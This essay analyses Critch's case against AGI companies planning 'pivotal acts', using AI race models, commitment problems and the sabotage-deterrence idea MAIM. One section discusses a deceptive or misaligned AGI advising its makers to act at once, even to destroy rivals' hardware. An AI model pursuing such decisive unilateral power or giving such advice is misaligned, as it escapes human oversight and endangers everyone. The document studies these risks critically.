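However, a departing employee may have misunderstood the plan. Taylor's former senior colleague thought she might have misunderstood him about this. He said that when he talked about what "we" might do, he meant humanity, and he suspected that she heard it as MIRI. He also said that he wanted every AGI team to think concretely about pivotal acts, and that he never had much confidence in the specific plan they had discussed. If he is right, a researcher could work at a small organisation for two years and still leave with the wrong idea of who was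 supposed to carry out the plan.

Other people close to MIRI disagree about what its plan was. One wrote that the plan was to build a friendly AI that would take over the world to reduce the risk of extinction, and thought this was a good plan. Another, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, instead remembered MIRI as trying to make technical progress on alignment, create a public research field and improve the judgement of key decision-makers.

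This affects Critch's argument in two ways. Rivals who know how unreliable such reports are may not take them very seriously. But a false rumour can also frighten them, so a company might suffer the consequences of an intention it never had.

### Pressure to act quickly

If the team eventually controls a powerful system, Critch expects its members to feel that they must use it to "finally make a difference". He also expects them to worry that if they wait, competitors may shut them down or at least prepare a defence. They will have worked toward this moment for years, so it will be hard to stop them from doing something rash that makes extinction more likely.

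One commenter agreed that rushing into a pivotal act with an AI that might not be aligned would be very dangerous, but thought a team could handle this with ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The team would compare the risk that its own AI is unaligned if it acts now with the risk that someone else will build an unaligned AI if it waits. The commenter asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased in this comparison.

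In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd observes that people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average person's. They may therefore count their own control over the future as a benefit of acting early. Selection could also favor teams that underestimate the danger, even if every team is honest. Suppose five teams have equally risky systems and each independently estimates the danger. The team with the lowest estimate will tend to act first, and it is also the most likely to have underestimated. Choosing staff for their willingness to act would make this worse.

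Herd's argument also exposes a weakness in Critch's, because the pressure might arise without any earlier intention. Herd expects that if nobody performs a pivotal act, AGI will spread to many groups and whoever attacks first will probably win. He concludes that the first groups to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act "even if it's risky". If so, a company that had never considered a pivotal act would feel much the same urgency as one that had planned one.

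The unprepared company might even behave worse. Bensinger believes that disaster is much more likely if people rush into a pivotal act at the last minute than if they have spent decades thinking about it and discussing it openly. This is a good argument for studying the question in advance, but less clearly one for having AGI companies prepare to do the act themselves, which is what Critch objects to.

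### Would an aligned AGI correct its makers?

Another commenter argued, under both of Critch's essays, that an organisation's early attitude to acting alone hardly matters if it does build an aligned AGI. An AGI that acts on its own judgement would perform a pivotal act or work through many institutions, whichever is better. If the AGI only follows instructions, its makers would ask it what to do, and it would change their minds if they were wrong about whether to act alone. Since everybody can foresee this, the commenter did not expect the organisation's attitude to affect its rivals either.

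Most of the harms Critch predicts would occur before there was an AGI to consult. By the time the AGI gave its advice, the company would already have hired its staff, lost its partners and frightened its competitors. The commenter's last step is supposed to deal with this, but it works only if the competitors expect the AGI to be aligned and its advice to be good for them. The AGI might advise its makers to destroy the competitors' hardware, and knowing that an AGI had recommended this would do little to reassure them.

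The objection also assumes that the makers know their AGI is aligned. Critch warns that it could be deceptive, or misaligned in ways that nobody understands. A deceptive AI can also advise the team to act now, and a team that has hoped for years to hear that advice would find it hard to question.

Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders, so even with a truly aligned AGI, the people in charge would decide what to ask. If they ask how to shut down their rivals, they may get an excellent plan without hearing whether they should. The objection is strongest when the makers are willing to ask whether they should and have good evidence that they can trust the answer. The AGI could then restrain the haste that Critch fears.

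Another reply in the discussion was that many institutions together might ensure that nobody builds an autonomous AGI until alignment is solved, so there would be no AGI to consult. The commenter accepted this, but said the question was then whether institutions could do this before a unilateral act became possible. They thought a Manhattan Project to solve the technical problem had a much better chance.

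### Willingness without a plan

Some defenders of pivotal acts agree with Critch that nobody should found a company to commit one. The commenter who proposed cost-benefit reasoning suggested a weaker norm, under which a good person who happens to end up with a sufficiently capable AI should take the opportunity to carry out a pivotal act. That person would have learned that AGI had arrived, that others were probably close behind, and that regulation had not stopped them. The commenter thought these facts could justify the act, even though planning it would have been a bad reason to found a company.

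The commenter did not expect this norm to make anybody race, because people who want to seize power will do so whatever the norm is, and good people should be equally happy if another good person gets there first.

Conditional willingness would avoid much of the harm Critch describes. A company with no plan has no need to recruit people for their hostility, and its departing employees have less to reveal. But Critch's second essay criticises institutions "aiming or willing" to carry out a pivotal act, so his criticism also covers those that are only willing. The claim that good people will be happy with each other's success is also doubtful. Critch notes that AGI companies have their own pet theories about how to make AI safe. One well-meaning company may believe that another's theory will kill everyone, and the other's good intentions will not reassure it.

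A company may be unable to follow Critch's advice, for a reason that mirrors another of Kavka's paradoxes. Kavka argues that a rational and moral agent cannot intend to do something that it knows it will have conclusive reasons not to do. N's leaders may therefore be unable to form the intention to retaliate, even if they see that they ought to form it. By the same reasoning, a company that is convinced it will have conclusive reasons to perform a pivotal act cannot sincerely intend to refrain. It can delete the plan from its documents and tell its staff not to discuss it, but it will still expect to act.

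To lose the intention, the company would have to stop believing the argument for it, which is presumably why Critch spends so much of his first essay attacking that argument. If the company doubts its own restraint, it could also give up the power to act alone by letting outsiders control how it uses its most powerful systems. Kavka describes the reverse case, in which a defender who doubts their own will to retaliate can hand control to someone more vengeful, or to a machine.

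## Would a plan to stop every rival make rivals race harder?

A company that learns of a competitor's plan to destroy its hardware can try to finish its own AGI first. Critch predicts that frightened companies would do this and take more risks along the way. He argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that the plan creates a winner-takes-all contest for control over the future and for the chance to apply one's own theory of AI safety. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he describes rivals who worry that the company planning the act will destroy the world by mistake, and who become desperate to "get there first" with their own pivotal act.

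Critch did not model this or give an example. Others have built several mathematical models of AI races that bear on his claim. These models include no measurements of real companies, but they show the assumptions under which a shutdown plan raises or lowers the risk.

### Enmity and cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

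Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

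- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth se to it, because the AI succeeds with probability s and a success is worth e more when it is the team's own. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams cut safety (s) until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. With n teams and enmity e, this happens when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − s, which equals 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk is 0% at an enmity of 0.5, 33% at 0.75 and 50% at 1.

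Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss plans to shut down rivals, so applying their result to Critch's claim requires assuming that such a plan raises enmity. That assumption seems reasonable for most competitors. A team that loses to an ordinary company can still sell products and influence how the technology develops, but it can do much less after the winner has melted its chips. But enmity could fall if the other teams believed that the winner would save them from somebody else's unsafe AGI.

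The size of the effect depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
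| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity means more risk in every column and throughout the model. But raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 adds 50 percentage points of risk when the teams know nothing about capability, and only 11 when each knows its own. In 2013 the paper described ignorance as close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know more about their own progress and can test each other's products, so the columns where teams have some information are probably more realistic.

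Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object to two of the original model's assumptions, that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, they relax both and still find that enmity raises the risk, more so when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

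They also find that a race is generally more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter more to the outcome. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and each team is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. This supports the case for pivotal acts, because a winner who halts every other project stops the losers from causing a disaster later. A shutdown plan could therefore make rivals race harder and still remove one source of danger. We can't use the original model to weigh these effects against each other, because in that model the first AI settles everything whether or not the winner planned to stop anyone.

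### One gamble or two

yefreitor's forum post *Claim* argues that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive a race. It compares a race in which the winner halts all other projects with one in which the winner does not. In the comparison, two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. If neither does, nothing changes and both get 0. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each. Suppose building the first safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to the other developer.

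If the winner halts the loser, the world takes one gamble even when both developers race, because the loser never finishes. If the winner leaves the loser alone, both developers finish, and both AIs have to be safe. At a risk of 60% per gamble, each racer can expect 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 = −0.3 from one gamble. (The 0.75 is the average of 1 and 0.5, since each is equally likely to win.) With two gambles, the chance that both AIs are safe is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and each racer can expect 0.16 × 0.75 − 0.84 = −0.72. The same calculation for three levels of risk gives these payoffs:

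| Risk per gamble | Racing alone | Holding back while the other races | Both race, winner halts loser | Both race, no halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.72 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

At 60%, the halt makes a mutual race possible. A developer whose rival is racing gets −0.3 by joining in and −0.4 by holding back, so it joins. Both would be better off if neither raced, when each would get 0, but neither gains by stopping alone, so the race is an equilibrium. Without the halt, joining in would give −0.72, so the developer would hold back. Its rival would then get −0.2 from racing alone and would do better to stop too. The risk of two dangerous AIs deters both developers from racing, and a plan to halt the loser removes that deterrent.

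Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium at 60% when the winner plans a halt. A developer does better to hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman (2024) see between states. At least with these payoffs, restraint would survive small mistakes, because a small chance that the rival races by mistake is well below two-thirds. Yefreitor concluded that restraint in this version would not survive them, but also warned that the results had not been carefully checked.

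At lower risks per gamble, the halt either leaves the total risk unchanged or reduces it. At 20%, without a halt, each developer would prefer to hold back if the other raced, since holding back is worth 0.2 and racing is worth 0.12, but each would rather the other held back. If one does, the total risk is 20% with or without the halt. If both race anyway, the halt cuts the total risk from 36% to 20%. At 10%, both race with or without the halt, and the halt cuts the total risk from 19% to 10%.

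With these payoffs, the plan can raise the total risk only when each gamble is more than 50% likely to end in catastrophe. Few AI developers say the odds are that high. But the 50% threshold comes from treating a catastrophe as being as bad as winning is good, which seems strange when the catastrophe is human extinction. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post that analyses a similar game, puts the threshold at 10% for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. A shutdown plan could therefore do harm at levels of risk that some developers accept.

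The same post assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. In the comments, its author considers dropping this assumption. If a misaligned AI built by a loser of the race could also cause doom, mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium when the risk is high enough. This agrees with yefreitor's result.

In both games, the developers agree about the danger. In reality, one may put the risk per gamble at 60% and another at 5%. The optimist will race whether or not anyone plans a halt, so the fear of two gambles deters only developers who were already worried. Giving up the plan to halt a rival would gain little if that rival dismisses the danger, as Yudkowsky thought Facebook's AI laboratory did.

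### A shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

It is tempting to assume that a large enough danger would eventually make everybody stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a draft from May of that year, argues that it would not. Two players are developing AGI, and either can deploy it at any time. The AGI has a value V and is aligned with probability π, which rises as the players spend longer on safety research. Deploying it costs I. If it is aligned, whoever comes second gets a share S of the value. If it is misaligned, both players lose D. The expected payoffs are:

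- For the leader, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- For the follower, SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them to decide whether to go first. The resulting rule is to deploy as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). D does not appear in this rule, so making the catastrophe worse does not delay anyone. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where waiting keeps the peace and only an attack causes the catastrophe, so the prospect of a worse war makes attacking less attractive.

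To illustrate with invented numbers, let I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 20 and S = 0. The players will deploy once V passes 1.25. Yet the expected cost of catastrophe is 4, so deployment is not worth its own costs until V reaches 6.25. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". At V = 5, for example, a player expects −1 from deploying first and −4 from coming second, so it deploys at an expected loss. If D rises to 100, the top of the region moves from 6.25 to 26.25 and the bottom stays at 1.25. When the follower gets nothing, any positive D creates such a region. (The draft's proof prints a more complicated condition, which does not follow from its own two thresholds.)

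Tan assumes S is close to 0 because an aligned AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, whatever the owner had planned. If the technology alone would leave the follower more, a shutdown plan might take that share away. Suppose the follower in the example could normally expect 30% of the value. The players would then wait until V reached about 3.1. If each learned that the other would leave it nothing, they would deploy at 1.25, with less safety research done. This is a more exact version of Critch's claim about winner-takes-all racing.

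S may not be so low. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a leader probably won't get far enough ahead for a decisive advantage, partly because current cybersecurity cannot stop states from stealing its models, which would let skilled competitors catch up. If so, a company could not rely on having time to destroy everyone else's hardware, and rivals who understood this would have less reason to fear its plan. The governments among them might still attack first.

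### Is somebody going to deploy anyway?

A year earlier, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, and one of them is certain to get AGI first. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

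A country whose rival is being cautious gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If c exceeds the gain, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to be cautious, and each needs only to be confident that the other will be.

A shutdown plan would make second place worse, which means a lower B. Take A = 10, x = 0.25 and c = 1.5. If B is 6, a country that accelerates gains 1 and loses 1.5, so neither of two cautious countries has a reason to accelerate. If the plan lowers B to 2 and the danger stays the same, accelerating gains 2 and still loses 1.5. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual caution is no longer stable. Abraham and colleagues did not apply their model to pivotal acts, but it offers perhaps the clearest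 support for Critch's argument.

The size of the catastrophe matters in the RAND model because the countries can avoid it if both are cautious. In Tan's game nobody can avoid it, because the comparison between leading and following assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's players are already in one and expect each other to accelerate.

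Suppose a player in Tan's game is unsure whether its rival will deploy, and both get 0 if both hold back. In the example with V = 5 and D = 20, the player should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to do so. If D is 100, deploying gives −17 and coming second gives −20, so the threshold rises to 85%. The size of the catastrophe no longer cancels out, and a worse one makes players more willing to hold back, as long as they have some trust in each other. A plan to stop every rival damages this trust, because a company that intends to use an AGI to destroy its competitors' hardware clearly intends to deploy one.

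The RAND report also models countries that choose a pace of development and keep to it until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. In the example with B = 2, when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, caution is stable if it earns a country just 0.06 more per round than abandoning it would. At a 90% chance, it has to earn 4.5 more. The fear of coming second therefore has little effect while AGI looks distant and much more when it looks close. In this model, most of the damage to cooperation would come in that later period, whereas Critch worried about companies that intend a pivotal act for years.

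*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that accumulating existential risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

### Benevolent preemption

So far, each developer has assumed that its own AGI is as safe as its rival's. Tan also considers "benevolent preemption", in which developers who think theirs is safer hurry to deploy first to protect everyone. The catastrophe term no longer cancels, because a developer who thinks this way believes catastrophe is less likely if it leads. This adds D(π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium", to the value of leading.

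In the earlier example, suppose a developer gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's 70%. With D = 20, the premium is 2, which is more than the deployment cost of 1, so the developer would deploy even an AGI with no commercial value to keep its rival from going first. With D = 100, the premium is 10, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe have the strongest motive to hurry. Both the developer and its rival can reason this way at the same time, though at most one of them can be right that its AGI is safer.

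Tan sees this reasoning in Musk's launch of xAI as a corrective to other companies, and in public arguments by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for staying at the frontier. These people also had commercial reasons to compete, and we can't tell from their statements how much the benevolent motive added. But the examples fit Critch's prediction that companies would race to apply their own theories of safety.

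Developers can have a motive to race even if nobody plans to shut anyone down, but such a plan would strengthen it, because only the winner's approach to safety would be tried. If the winner let others continue, a developer that came second could still offer a safer system or help fix the winner's. A developer whose hardware the winner had destroyed could do neither.

The premium can also be negative. A developer that gives itself a 70% chance of alignment and its rival 80% would wait until V reached about 4.3, whereas it would deploy at 1.4 if it thought the two chances were equal. A shutdown plan might therefore slow the race if it belonged to a group that all its rivals considered safer than themselves. Such a group would be hard to find among companies that compete for the same customers and staff. Some were founded because their founders thought the others were not careful enough.

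Tan argues that a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster that people survive, may convince developers that D is larger than they had thought. This would not slow players for whom D cancels, and it would speed up those who believe that they are the safest. Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs. The calls for a possible slowdown after this year's hacking incidents suggest that some company leaders would rather not race, but Tan could reply that asking for a joint slowdown is a way of asking for different payoffs.

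### Sharing the prize or paying for the danger

If developers race because second place is worthless, one remedy is to make second place worth more. Tan calculates that the suicide region disappears when the follower's share S reaches (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 4/9, or about 44%, in the running example. The required share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse, and with an equal split nobody gains by going first. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the extraordinary profits from AGI.

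A plan to stop every rival normally makes losing the race worse for them. A company could offset this by announcing that it would end all other AGI projects and then give their owners a large part of the proceeds. Rivals who want money would then have less reason to race. The offer would do less for the rivals Critch describes, who want a say in the future or believe that the winner's safety methods will fail and cause a catastrophe, after which a share of the profits would be worth nothing.

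The other remedy is to make the leader pay for the danger it creates. Before deploying, a developer would have to deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because only the leader can lose this money, its effect does not cancel out. Tan finds that the liability has to equal 2D for the leader to wait as long as both players together would want, since each would lose D in a catastrophe. Forfeiture has to depend on the certificate because nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

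Tan concedes that no company or state could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but notes that smaller deposits would still delay deployment somewhat. Tan also admits that a developer about to gain total dominance might consider the deposit worth losing. This applies especially to anyone planning an invasive pivotal act. They have already decided to break property law for the good of humanity, so losing a deposit would probably not stop them.

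Monitoring has a similar limit. The leader can take its time if reliable inspections show that a rival is years from AGI, but a developer that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat. A known plan to shut down rivals would make this situation more dangerous, because the slower developer would expect to lose its hardware as well as the race.

### Would the race happen without the plan?

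One objection is that companies and countries already have plenty of reasons to race, even if they don't fear a pivotal act. Abraham and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that AI could be worth up to $25.6 trillion a year. They also mention the White House's July 2025 plan for American leadership in AI, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin urging the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Critch himself reported that the leading companies of 2022 did not seem to intend pivotal acts. If he was right, such intentions explain little of the racing since then.

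The models partly support this. In the RAND game, two countries already in a prisoner's dilemma both accelerate, and making second place worse does not change what they do. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rise in already high enmity likewise adds less risk when there are more teams. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 60% at an enmity of 0.5, 73% at 0.75 and 80% at 1. The last step adds 7 percentage points, compared with 17 when there are only two teams.

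Seven points would still be a great deal if the disaster were human extinction. Only a few companies are near the frontier at once, so a change in how one of them behaves can matter more than it would in a crowded market. A company that comes second in an ordinary market usually keeps its buildings and many of its customers, and can try again with the next product. In the contest that Critch fears, companies would expect to lose everything permanently, which would be a new motive even for those that already work hard to win.

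The plan could do more harm when people try to stop the race. A company racing for profit can accept a pause that binds its competitors equally, because it loses sales but keeps its position. If it believes that a competitor secretly intends to finish and then destroy everyone else's hardware, it cannot safely accept a pause without very good inspections. In the RAND example, suppose both countries start with c = 0.5. They race with or without a shutdown plan, so the plan makes no visible difference. New evidence then persuades them that the danger is worse, and c rises to 1.5. If second place is worth 6, they can now agree to be cautious, and neither gains by cheating. If a shutdown plan has reduced that value to 2, each still gains by cheating and the race continues.

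## How would governments respond to a bid for decisive advantage?

A government that fears a rival's AGI can hurry to build its own, spy on the rival project, sabotage it or bomb its facilities. If one country seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, others may use force while they still have a chance of succeeding, even if that country has promised not to harm them.

### Why a promise of restraint may not help

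Suppose two countries, A and B, share something worth 100. Each would lose 20 in a war and have an even chance of winning everything, so each would expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. An equal split gives each 50, so neither wants to fight. Then A learns that B will have a superintelligence next year, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. After that, B can take what it likes, and A expects to keep only 5. A would now do better to attack at once, while it can still expect 30 from a war.

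B can promise to keep the equal split, which both countries prefer to war. But once B has its superintelligence, nothing will force it to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. With these numbers, A should wait only if it thinks B is more than 56% likely to keep its word.

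B may be entirely sincere in promising to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from such an assurance by the United States. A also has to worry that B will lose control of its system. The AI Safety Newsletter describes such a loss of control as a threat to the security of every state, and B's promise would not protect A from it even if A fully believed the promise.

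If nuclear weapons raise each side's loss from war from 20 to 60, A expects −10 from fighting and 5 from waiting, so it waits. But A might find a less destructive way to fight. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that a country could attack only its rival's AI infrastructure, hoping that the rival would not respond to such a limited attack with nuclear weapons. According to the paper, having non-nuclear methods may make an attack more likely, because the attack looks less likely to escalate.

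They also argue that a superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce the incentives for a first strike by favoring weapons that could survive one. A superintelligence that could find and disable those weapons would restore those incentives.

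### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that governments can turn this danger into a form of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

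Under MAIM, each government watches its rivals' most advanced projects. When a project seems to be approaching a dangerous point, rival governments signal their alarm, then sabotage it covertly, and attack it openly only as a last resort. A government that expects to lose its project before finishing it has less reason to start. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM has rivals act before the builder has attacked anyone. The threat can work even if the builder would never find out who sabotaged the project.

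Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. This addresses the commitment problem, because a state's promise to stop short of superintelligence is more believable if rivals can still wreck its project when it breaks that promise. They hope the arrangement would last some years, until states developed better ways of checking on each other.

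### Can rivals see the bid in time, and where is the line?

One objection to MAIM is that rivals may not know what is happening inside a project. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a sudden advance could surprise governments, and Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry about attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but reply that any race to superintelligence creates them, with or without MAIM. This reply is only partly convincing, because a government that has prepared sabotage and announced when it would use it may act on a false alarm that another government would have waited to check.

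Governments may also have too little time to act. MAIM is chiefly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, argued that this could take days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. If those projections are wrong, they propose that governments use inspections to agree on an earlier threshold.

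It is also unclear when a project would cross the line into a recursion, which is supposed to be fully autonomous, unlike research in which AI only helps people. An intelligence agency would find it hard to tell from outside when the research no longer depended on people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the early stages of such a feedback loop have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do crucial work in AI engineering.

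Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter people. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive an attack would have to be. But the comparison makes MAIM look stronger than it is, because a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, whereas a company could gradually hand its research over to AI without its own government noticing.

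Rehman and colleagues also doubt that sabotage is a severe enough punishment. A country loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or rivals destroy it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, even a 5% chance of escaping sabotage could make the attempt worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined builder would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose slower, less dangerous methods. It would also reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate, and others could then consider "sober next steps". They leave these steps vague, but war is probably the threat that matters against a builder this determined.

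*Against racing to AGI* adds that sabotage cannot stop the spread of better algorithms and chips, which may eventually make large data centres unnecessary. MAIM would therefore only delay superintelligence. If AI projects also became resistant to covert interference, rivals' only option would be open attack, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one building could start a nuclear crisis. The paper does not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

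### Would a government really attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would use force to stop such a bid. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack on data centres might not end the project, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon has also argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

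The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely site of conflict between the United States and China. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers threatened with subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars.

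Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the trailing countries regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players in a war game risk nothing and already know that the technology will work, but it suggests that attacking seems reasonable to people who accept the premise of a decisive advantage. That premise is also the main reason for racing, so a government that bases its own project on it cannot easily assume that its rivals are unaware of it.

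### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman use this point to argue that a race would be self-defeating. If superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a race could provoke a war, and losing control of the system would be catastrophic. Even a controlled system could give a few people overwhelming power within their own country. With these dangers included, they argue, the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. They illustrate it with these payoffs, with the country's own payoff given first:

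| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Country races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The paper's table makes sense only if one reads the column player's payoff first. Otherwise a country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, which contradicts the text.)

If both countries hold back, neither has a reason to change course. The same is true if both race, although both are much worse off. With these payoffs, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than 89% likely to race. Even quite unreliable inspections could therefore give each side enough confidence to hold back.

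An example in the same paper is much less reassuring. In it, the United States believes that a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, they will build the system, because 10% is less than 20%. A fairly small suspicion is enough to start a race in this case. The example leaves out the danger of war and the effects on American democracy. If these added more than 10 percentage points to the risk of building, the leaders would do better to refrain. Whether the governments face a trust dilemma therefore depends on how seriously they take these dangers.

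*Against racing to AGI* reaches a trust dilemma in four steps. It starts with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume and revises them after each part of its argument. A single country's payoffs change as follows:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing advocate's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
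| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the row where the decisive advantage is in doubt, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, according to the paper. But a country there loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains if its rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race. Only the benefits of cooperation produce a trust dilemma, in which a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race.

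The paper warns that only the order of its payoffs matters, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. But the order does show a difference between the two papers. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing are enough to make restraint attractive. In *Against racing to AGI*, restraint also has to bring added benefits, such as joint safety research or better relations. If governments could not arrange these benefits, any mistrust would again lead to a race.

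### Does racing make the other side race?

*Against racing to AGI* argues that when one country races, its rival may believe it must race too, or wrongly conclude that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief that a race is inevitable could then be self-fulfilling. Critch makes a similar claim about companies, though a government can start a race without planning to shut anyone down.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the AI race, as concluding that people and organisations associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China was racing. They also doubt that Washington has consistently behaved as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some highly capable chips to China. The three risks in their title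 are that the United States could lose a race, provoke a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls.

This evidence is a better guide to what China says and spends openly than to what it would do if superintelligence seemed a year away. A secret programme would leave few public traces, although a very large one would need data centres that satellites can see. Since no open race is under way, American policy could still make one more likely.

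### The case for a democratic lead

Some people think restraint is the more dangerous choice, because an authoritarian government might not hold back too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that with superintelligence, "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Katzke and Futerman quote a similar argument from Amodei, who wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority".

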